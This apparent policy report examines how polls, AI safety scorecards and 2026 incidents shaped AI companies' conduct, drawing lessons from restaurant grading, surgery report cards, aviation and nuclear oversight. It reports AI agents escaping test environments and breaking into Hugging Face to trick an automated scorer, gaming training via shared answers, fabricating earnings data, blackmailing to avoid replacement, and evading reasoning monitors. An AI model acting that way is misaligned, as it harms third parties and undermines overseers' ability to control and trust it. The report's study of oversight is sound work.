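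The Quinnipiac result is the most useful, because its two polls clearly fall on either side of the July disclosures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes opinion as little changed. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Opinion may have changed little because break-ins by agents were not the kind of danger most people had in mind.

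Negative views rose 3 points between the August and September polls, to their highest level since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But if the August poll had about as many respondents as September's 1,277, a change at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. August is also a poor baseline because the first disclosures had already come out.

Warnings from within the AI industry could easily explain the rise, since its timing fits them at least as well as it fits the break-ins. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, notes that earlier in September an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over the danger of human extinction, and a colleague had put the chance of it within a decade above 10%. Leading companies had also called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed that news.

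The low point in September may not have lasted, whatever caused it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a 10-point recovery by early October. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance would produce a swing that large only about 2% of the time. Among Republicans, net favorability fell from +17 in December 2025 to -1 in September, then rose to +15 in October. In the weeks before the October survey, Trump held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves, which may have reassured his supporters. But most Americans had heard little or nothing about the order he signed there.

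*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the source of the Gallup figures, does not give the survey dates, so trust may have fallen before July. The question also covered businesses of every kind. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and in the same survey that group had become much more worried about jobs.

Other polls that fall also found Americans uneasy about AI. Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held that view in October. According to Roser, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. Each result is a single reading, so neither can show whether opinion had changed.

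### Did OpenAI alone lose trust?

All four repeated questions were about AI or businesses in general, so they cannot show whether people blamed OpenAI. YouGov found that preference for ChatGPT fell 5.9 points between February and July, but only the last ten days of July came after OpenAI's announcement. Even a sudden 10-point drop on July 21 would have lowered the month's average by only about 3 points, so most of the loss probably came earlier.

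Growth across the chatbot app market had been slowing for months before July, so later losses may not be a reaction to the break-ins. In July, Meta AI's share of daily US users rose from 15% to 18% while the other apps were flat or down, according to Apptopia's August brief. In August most chatbot apps lost users, and Meta AI again gained. Meta's models had no known break-ins, so this shift would be expected if people were punishing the companies involved, but Meta AI users spent less than half as long in the app each day as ChatGPT users did.

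Polling on the companies' leaders does not show that OpenAI's reputation suffered more than Anthropic's. In October, Navigator Research found that 13% of Americans viewed OpenAI's Sam Altman favorably and 22% unfavorably. For Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the figures were 6% and 12%. Among people with a view, the favorable shares were similar, at 37% for Altman and 33% for Amodei. After a summer of incidents at both companies, 65% of Americans were still unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei.

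Judging by these polls, the break-ins probably did little lasting damage to the industry's standing with the public. They may have done more damage among business customers or regulators, whom the polls did not cover.

### After the scorecards came out

Both editions of the AI Safety Index got news coverage, including articles by AFP and Axios on the July grades. Coverage of the December grades does not appear to have drawn people to Anthropic, the top-graded company. Claude's share of daily US app users was under 2% in December and about 1.5% in January, and it rose sharply only in February, when Anthropic was advertising heavily. Grok kept gaining users throughout the winter, although its maker had a D.

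The July edition is harder to assess because it came out two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and the monthly figures cover both events. Meta moved up two places in the ranking, and Meta AI gained users that month. The scorecard probably did not cause that gain, since Anthropic came first again and Claude's share did not grow.

The December grades had no visible effect on trust figures either. Average net trust in AI brands peaked in October 2025 and had begun to fall before the grades appeared. Laughlin links the decline to news of layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Anthropic's small gain in the year to April can't be attributed to the grades alone, because the same period included the weakened pledge and the Pentagon dispute. A good grade might have added a point or so to Anthropic's net trust without being detectable.

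Businesses might pay more attention to grades than the public does. By March 2026, 56% of organizations that paid for generative AI used Anthropic, up from 29% a year earlier, according to Ramp purchasing data published by Digiday. But Anthropic also released several successful business products in that time, and the yearly figures cannot separate their effect from that of its safety reputation.

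### Comparing the three responses

The responses are measured in different units, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Claude's downloads doubled in two days, which is far outside normal variation. Poll changes after the break-ins were either within the range of chance or gone within a month, and any response to the scorecards was too small to see in these data.

Part of the difference may come from how researchers measured each response. Installing a free app takes a minute, and tracking firms estimate downloads every day. Trust changes more slowly, and pollsters usually report it monthly or yearly. The Pentagon dispute also gave people an obvious choice between two companies, whereas the break-ins involved both and gave users little reason to switch between them.

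Some of the missing evidence may already exist. YouGov has tracked individual AI brands every day since mid-January 2026, and Morning Consult has done so for longer. If they published weekly results for each company around February 27, July 7 and July 21, researchers could check whether trust in Anthropic or OpenAI moved more than trust in Microsoft, which was not at the center of any of these events. Only Morning Consult's records go back to the December scorecard. With a weekly sample of 1,000 people, researchers could reliably detect a change in OpenAI's net trust only if it was about 6 points or more.

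## Evidence from other industries on grades and accident reports

Restaurants, hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants and chemical companies were judged by grades or accidents long before AI companies were, so researchers have had time to study the results. Grades changed what firms did, but sometimes only in ways that improved the grade, as when heart surgeons avoided the sickest patients. Airlines lost surprisingly little business after crashes. The most promising arrangements are confidential reports of near misses in aviation and confidential inspections of nuclear plants by other operators. The evidence for both comes from history and case studies, because no one has been able to test them against a comparison group.

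### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grade cards after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings in November 1997. A month later, in response to the footage, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display the cards, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the scores. Under the new system, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

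Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection scores with tax records of sales at 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that compulsory display of grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose 0.7% at those with a B and fell 1% at those with a C. Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had made no difference to its revenue.

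Inspectors' grading also changed, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner. Scores were smoothly distributed before the cards, but afterwards they spiked sharply at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Scores had also dropped in November 1997, presumably because the television report made inspectors stricter. A grade can therefore reflect a well-known incident if the grader has heard about it. By the end of 1998 about 70% of restaurants scored above 90, so customers could no longer learn much from an A.

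Jin and Leslie then looked for an effect on health. They compared hospital admissions for illnesses that people almost always catch from food with admissions for other digestive illnesses and with the rest of California. They estimated that compulsory display had reduced the food-related admissions by 20%. Officials or commentators cited this finding in 61% of the debates about adopting restaurant grades that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

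Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20% result but showed that it probably had another cause. In the mid-1990s Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. The outbreak was fading when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. Neighboring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had just introduced grades, and found the same apparent benefit. The benefit disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties.

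Jin and Leslie (2019), replying in an article with the same title, agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties as well. A restaurant chain might raise its standards everywhere, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. It is also hard to see why the cards would reduce illness more in Orange County than in Los Angeles itself.

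Whether the cards prevented illness is still unknown. One of the new analysis's main estimates is zero effect, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% in admissions to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. The cards clearly affected where people ate and what inspectors wrote down.

Los Angeles had around 20,000 restaurants and hundreds of relevant hospital admissions a year, yet experienced economists still seem to have mistaken the end of an outbreak for an effect of restaurant grades. Anyone studying whether scorecards make nine AI companies safer will have much less data.

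Grades may at least improve practice beyond what reputation alone achieves. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchisees tended to free-ride on the chain's name. Posted grades still significantly improved hygiene.

A grade's effect also depends on how it is displayed. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco. Posting the scores reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. People choosing a chatbot don't normally see its maker's safety grade on the download page, which may help explain why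 the AI Safety Index had no visible effect on app use.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both kinds that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise the hospitals that took the hardest cases would look the worst. But surgeons could still improve a published rate by turning away patients they could tell were sicker than their records suggested.

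*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether doctors had become choosier about their patients, using records of older Americans from 1987 to 1994. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have almost no control over who arrives with a heart attack. So if bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier while heart attack patients did not, doctors were probably selecting healthier patients for surgery.

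The study found that, compared with other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania had been 3.7% to 5.3% less ill in the year before surgery, measured by their hospital spending and days in the hospital. Heart attack patients as a group had not become healthier. They became more likely to have a bypass, but the whole increase was among the less severely ill.

As a result, heart failure readmissions among sicker patients rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

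Among bypass patients alone, the death rate in the year after admission fell by about 1 percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the change in who got the operation, though previous researchers had taken similar figures as evidence that the report cards dramatically improved care.

One apparent benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, where care may have been better. Dranove and colleagues warn that they could observe at most the first four years, and that the long-run benefits might be large. Hospitals and surgeons with poor results could eventually improve or stop operating.

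AI companies could face the same temptation wherever they control which cases count. If graders scored chatbots by how many users harmed themselves after a conversation, a company could improve its score by blocking everyone who mentioned suicide, even if those people then had nobody to talk to. To detect this, a grader would have to follow everyone at risk, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients, not just those the company chose to serve.

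### Why raters disagree about the same company

Investors who care about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct often rely on commercial ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading raters. Across 924 companies, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. The ESG ratings scored 0.55 on a standard measure of agreement among several raters, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions.

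Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, which allowed them to separate three causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One rater considers lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Two raters consider both, but one gives labor practices more weight | 6% |

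Disputes about the AI Safety Index are often about how it weights different topics, such as whether it gives too much attention to extreme risks. If AI grading resembles ESG rating, agreeing on weights would resolve very little, and graders would do better to agree on how to measure a single thing, such as how well a company monitors its own models.

Credit raters agree so closely partly because they all predict the same well-defined event, a failure to repay. Nobody has defined good ESG conduct or AI safety that clearly. Berg and colleagues argue that disagreement among ESG raters weakens companies' reasons to improve, since an action that raises a company's rating with one rater may not raise it with another.

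Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, which explained 15% of the variation in category scores. They could measure it because several raters had scored the same categories. The AI Safety Index may have the same problem, but too few groups grade AI companies to measure it this way. The index and SaferAI overlap in only one category, safety frameworks.

The rank correlation between those two scorecards is 0.9, higher than the correlation between any two ESG raters. But it is based on only five companies, too few to conclude that AI graders are more reliable.

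### What a crash costs an airline

Few incidents are as salient as a plane crash. Airlines are insured against most of the direct costs, but they can't insure against losing passengers afterward. Some economists argued that the threat of losing passengers was enough to keep airlines safe.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared airlines' traffic after accidents with the traffic otherwise expected. They found little or no response from passengers before US deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Airlines' share prices did fall by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with an accident's total harm to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average loss in share value at $4.5 million and the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's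 revenue, or around $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found larger movements in share prices but attributed them to investors treating airline stocks as short-term investments. They concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct motive to become safer.

When passengers do react, the reaction may not last. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1990) studied travel agents' bookings on 14 routes. About one in three passengers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, DC-10 bookings had recovered to within 10% of their previous level. Polls moved little after the AI break-ins of 2026.

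A regulator can make an accident much more expensive for a manufacturer. After another DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost about another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. Researchers disagree about how much of that loss lasted, and investors may have feared costly repairs more than a damaged reputation. Still, the grounding gave McDonnell Douglas a reason to fix problems even though passengers soon forget crashes. Crashes have probably made aviation safer mainly because investigators and regulators respond to them.

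### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

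1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did. Those who want protection from penalties must file within ten days.
2. Experienced aviation analysts read the report and may call the person who sent it to ask for details.
3. If they see a hazard that needs prompt attention, NASA alerts the FAA or another organization that can fix it.
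4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, with a date stamp, and keeps no copy.
5. NASA removes other identifying details and adds the report to a public database. It also publishes lessons from the reports in a newsletter.
6. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it. But it will not fine the person or suspend their license if the violation was inadvertent, they have had no other recent violation and they can show the date-stamped slip.

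Accidents and crimes do not qualify for this protection. The FAA may not use the reports themselves to punish people for anything else.

By design, reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can't be used to rank airlines, since an airline with many reports may simply have conscientious pilots. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs. But they can show that a particular hazard exists, such as a confusing chart or a badly placed switch.

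It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because the whole country adopted it at once and aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving over the same decades. The case for it rests on individual hazards that reports revealed and on the reasonable idea that near misses are much more common than crashes.

In the AI break-ins of 2026, as in the TWA crash, one company's warning signs did not promptly reach others. OpenAI staff saw the signs in late May, but Anthropic did not search its own test records until OpenAI went public in July. A confidential report in May might have prompted an earlier search, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognized that the signs mattered to other companies.

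### Inspections by other nuclear operators

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island convinced US nuclear utilities that one careless operator could ruin all of them. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees (1994) tells INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant every year or two. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, interviewing them and checking records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the rating with other utilities but not with the public. Rees describes an annual closed meeting at which INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives one another's latest ratings, by name. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums, so a bad rating is expensive as well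 as embarrassing.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not improve enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment of management, and top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator behind it.

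Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell by well over half across the industry during the 1980s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there was no group of US plants outside INPO to compare its members with.

Most nuclear utilities also had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. AI companies have no such monopoly, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things of great commercial value.

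### Chemical companies without inspectors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also followed a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The US trade association made its members adopt principles and management practices. During the program's first decade, the association did not require outside checks on whether members followed these practices and principles, and it had no explicit penalties for members who did badly.

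King and Lenox (2000) tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used US government data on toxic releases from individual plants, including those owned by members and non-members. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members.

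The comparison shows that outsiders should not have treated membership as a sign of faster improvement. It does not prove that joining made companies worse, because members differed from non-members in ways the data may not capture. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

The chemical industry created Responsible Care, and the nuclear power industry created INPO, because each feared for its shared reputation. The main differences were that INPO sent people into the plants and that plants with poor ratings faced consequences.

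### Which conditions AI companies meet

The table compares these arrangements on four conditions that seem to affect whether they work. "Not needed" means the arrangement does not depend on people volunteering information.

| Arrangement | Outcomes to count | Access | Protection for reporters | Penalty | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Illnesses, though few are traceable | Inspectors visit at random times | Not needed | Lost customers, or closure | Better scores; health effect unproven |
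| Surgery report cards | Deaths after surgery | Detailed clinical records | Not needed | Damaged reputation | Worse for sicker patients, at least at first |
| Public reaction to crashes | Crashes, which are rare | Passengers know little | Not needed | Small and brief | Probably little |
| Near-miss reports in aviation | None that allow ranking | First-hand accounts from staff | Strong | Waived for most honest mistakes | Probably positive |
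| Nuclear peer inspections | Unplanned shutdowns | About two weeks inside each plant | Ratings kept from the public | Peer pressure, premiums and a regulator | Probably positive |
| Responsible Care, first decade | Toxic releases | No required outside checks | None specified | None explicit | Slower improvement than non-members |

No single condition is enough. The surgery report cards had countable outcomes, good records and a real penalty, and doctors responded by changing which patients they treated. The penalty may have been part of the problem, because it was based on a number that doctors could improve without improving care. The two confidential arrangements discourage cheating in different ways. NASA does not rank anyone, and INPO's inspectors know the work well enough to notice when a plant has only prepared for their visit.

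Outcomes are harder for outsiders to count at AI companies than in the other industries. Critics of the chemical industry could look up toxic releases in a government database, but outsiders depend on a company or a victim to announce an AI break-in.

Outside evaluators' access is better but uneven. Evaluators such as METR have tested some companies' unreleased models, but they generally saw only what each company agreed to show them. By contrast, a restaurant in Los Angeles could not decline an inspection, and a nuclear utility that refused an INPO evaluation would have trouble getting insurance.

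The AI industry mostly lacks protection for people who report their own mistakes. Some AI companies have whistleblowing policies, but those mainly help employees who want to report someone else's wrongdoing. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet needs assurance that admitting it will not end their career. No neutral body appears to collect such admissions from all the leading AI companies and pass on the lessons. Laws requiring companies to report incidents would fill only part of this gap, since a company can report only what its staff are willing to tell it.

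AI companies face penalties, mainly lawsuits over harm to users, but these have little connection to grades. The only automatic consequence of an F on the AI Safety Index is bad publicity. A customer or insurer could change that by basing its terms on the results of outside inspections, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. The inspections would need to come first, because today's scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Attaching money to them would give companies a strong reason to write better documents, even if their safety practices stayed the same.

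## How AI companies respond to grades and to incidents

AI companies have made their most expensive known safety changes after incidents. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, each time after models had reached the internet without permission. After low grades on the AI Safety Index, companies mostly answered more questions and published fuller documents, although Meta also tested its models more. New laws and more dangerous models were pushing companies to make such changes too, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused them. Judging companies by grades or incidents can also reward the wrong behavior, because good documents raise grades and the company that searches hardest for incidents can be hurt by finding them.

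### What companies did after low grades

Some companies began cooperating with the graders. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Future of Life Institute's press release for the December edition, announced that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He has an interest in believing that. Participation did not grow after December, and xAI stopped answering after getting a D.

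Answering a survey takes little effort, so a better test is whether companies fixed what the graders had marked down. Meta provides the best evidence that some did. Its grade rose by July partly because it had tested its models more, which was a change in practice, and partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework. But a California law began requiring large developers to publish frameworks in January 2026, between the two editions, and that may explain the added detail. Meta also had a new flagship model to test, regardless of its grade.

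Companies made the fewest visible changes in the area where their grades were lowest. In December, reviewers complained that no company had a robust strategy for controlling systems smarter than people, and they made much the same complaint in July. Nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, whereas a company can rewrite a policy in weeks.

The December reviewers also urged OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI followed this advice, and even if it did, the grade might not be the reason. According to Cumming, current-harms scores had fallen largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT, so the deaths and lawsuits were putting pressure on OpenAI both directly and through the grade.

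Companies don't appear to have used their grades much in advertising or policy papers, perhaps because a C+ is unlikely to impress anyone. OpenAI has made more use of its own incident, which was embarrassing but can also advertise how capable its models are. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper from October 2026, presents the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. OpenAI's first announcement of the break-in, in July, also encouraged cybersecurity teams to apply for the same access to its models that OpenAI was by then giving Hugging Face.

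### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI interrupted some of its own research and training in response to the break-in. It first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed this work to resume case by case. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

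OpenAI said it slowed down both because of the break-in and because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. So a test result, the kind of evidence scorecards reward companies for collecting, contributed to the pause. OpenAI might have had to make some of the same changes for Astra even if nothing had gone wrong in July.

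The second pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1. In early July, OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests just two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal server, which seems to have been a larger breach. OpenAI had become much more cautious, but the September breach also shows that the controls it announced in August were not yet sufficient.

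### Whether the fixes reached the wider cause

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did more than repair the software flaws that let its agents out, as its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and later announcements describe. A company under public pressure might have fixed only the failure that made the news.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
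| Agents escaped a test environment through a shared service | Stronger isolation, and no live internet during frontier training | A model got out again in September, before the ban on live internet |
| Monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover the test | These monitors must now cover all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A model's written reasoning may not reveal its aims |
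| Staff let the test continue after an alert | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can rule out real danger within 30 minutes | Staff have to follow the rule under pressure |
| Agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible | Training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Models may behave differently in new situations |

The new rule for alerts may be the most important change, because staff now need a good reason to let a test continue. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate. The company can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, so a dangerous run should end within about an hour of detection, whereas the agents spent days getting into Hugging Face.

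OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is probably an optimistic test, because OpenAI had already used lessons from this incident to improve the monitors. A different kind of attack might be harder to catch. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports that research, including some at Anthropic, has found that models' written reasoning does not always reflect their real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimize this risk.

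People disagree about the wider cause. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Some of OpenAI's own evidence supports them. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI already had those protections but had left them off for the test.

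*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the company's findings, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly mundane. OpenAI's data also give this view some support. Attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved, and the training then reinforced them. Better isolation would contain a model with that tendency but would not remove the tendency. OpenAI is trying to improve isolation and remove the tendency, but it is easier to confirm that a model has no internet connection than that it no longer tends to cheat.

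Anthropic's explanation also broadened beyond the operational failure it first blamed. In July, it was already promising more training to correct one model's conduct. By August 31, it attributed the incidents partly to its models' tendency to reason their way to a convenient conclusion and their willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four break-ins happened in tests built by one outside partner, and that partners must now meet certain requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards. Those requirements address the operational failure. The flaws in the models are harder to fix, and Anthropic had already described both in earlier system cards.

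### What outside reviewers were asked to examine

Both companies brought in METR after their incidents, but a company that commissions a review can limit what it covers. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee work in its offices for a total of six days, according to a statement quoted by beSpacific (2026). They mostly examined July 7 to 13, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers could therefore say a good deal about how the agents behaved, but little about why OpenAI had failed to act on the warning signs in late May.

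The review still corrected the public account. OpenAI had announced in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the outside report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, and that OpenAI's omitted the instructions the company had given the agents. OpenAI provided METR with about 1,300 records of agents' activity, complete with their reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent.

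On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's next review of Anthropic came out five days later, but under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published. METR expects different terms in future.

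The incidents were probably one reason for the new arrangement, because Anthropic had been discussing a review with METR since July. Another was the agreement AI executives made with President Trump in late September to adopt voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes this as a deal for the industry to police itself. Anthropic mentions the agreement in its announcement. A company might welcome evaluators to repair its reputation, to avoid regulation or because it wants their help, and its conduct would look the same in each case.

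### What a company risks by being candid

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, and it made headlines. More than a year later, Axios reported that Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, still listed blackmail in tests among the warning signs about AI.

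Anthropic's announcement of its models' break-ins got a similar reception. One headline listed by Constellation Research, a technology research firm, was "Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies: Real worry or marketing?" So Anthropic faced suspicion both for what its models had done and for admitting it. But the timing helped the company, because its announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when such news was less shocking. Anthropic also used the announcement to point out that it had found its incidents through a proactive review and that its models had not needed to break out.

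OpenAI stayed silent about another incident, and the result was worse because the news coverage became partly about concealment. Its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, with little apparent damage. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers made the episode public on September 4, and that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed it. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had seen the posts as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and that no clear standard existed for reporting them.

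If being caught hiding an incident damages a company's reputation three times as much as announcing it, a company that cares only about its reputation will hide any incident that has less than a one-in-three chance of coming out. Many break-ins may be that unlikely to come out, since the victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Outside reviewers with broad access raise the chance of exposure, and laws can increase the penalty for being caught.

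So far, bad publicity seems to have increased disclosure more than it has reduced it. Anthropic continued to describe its models' flaws in system cards after the blackmail headlines. Eleven days after admitting to the wiki episode, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six more cases. In one, models used an internal software repository to exchange answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate. In another, a model invented earnings data it could not find.

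Under this framework, any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The company promises to publish cases that need no further investigation within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, have no deadline, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who think the company has wrongly decided not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI had promised the framework in its wiki admission, and it came so soon afterward that the exposure almost certainly affected its timing.

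OpenAI also got some bad publicity for these reports. Fried and Sabin wrote that the Hugging Face breach increasingly looked like more than a one-off. Their conclusion is fair, but a company that kept similar cases to itself would not have faced it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say what information was involved. It also said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

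The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

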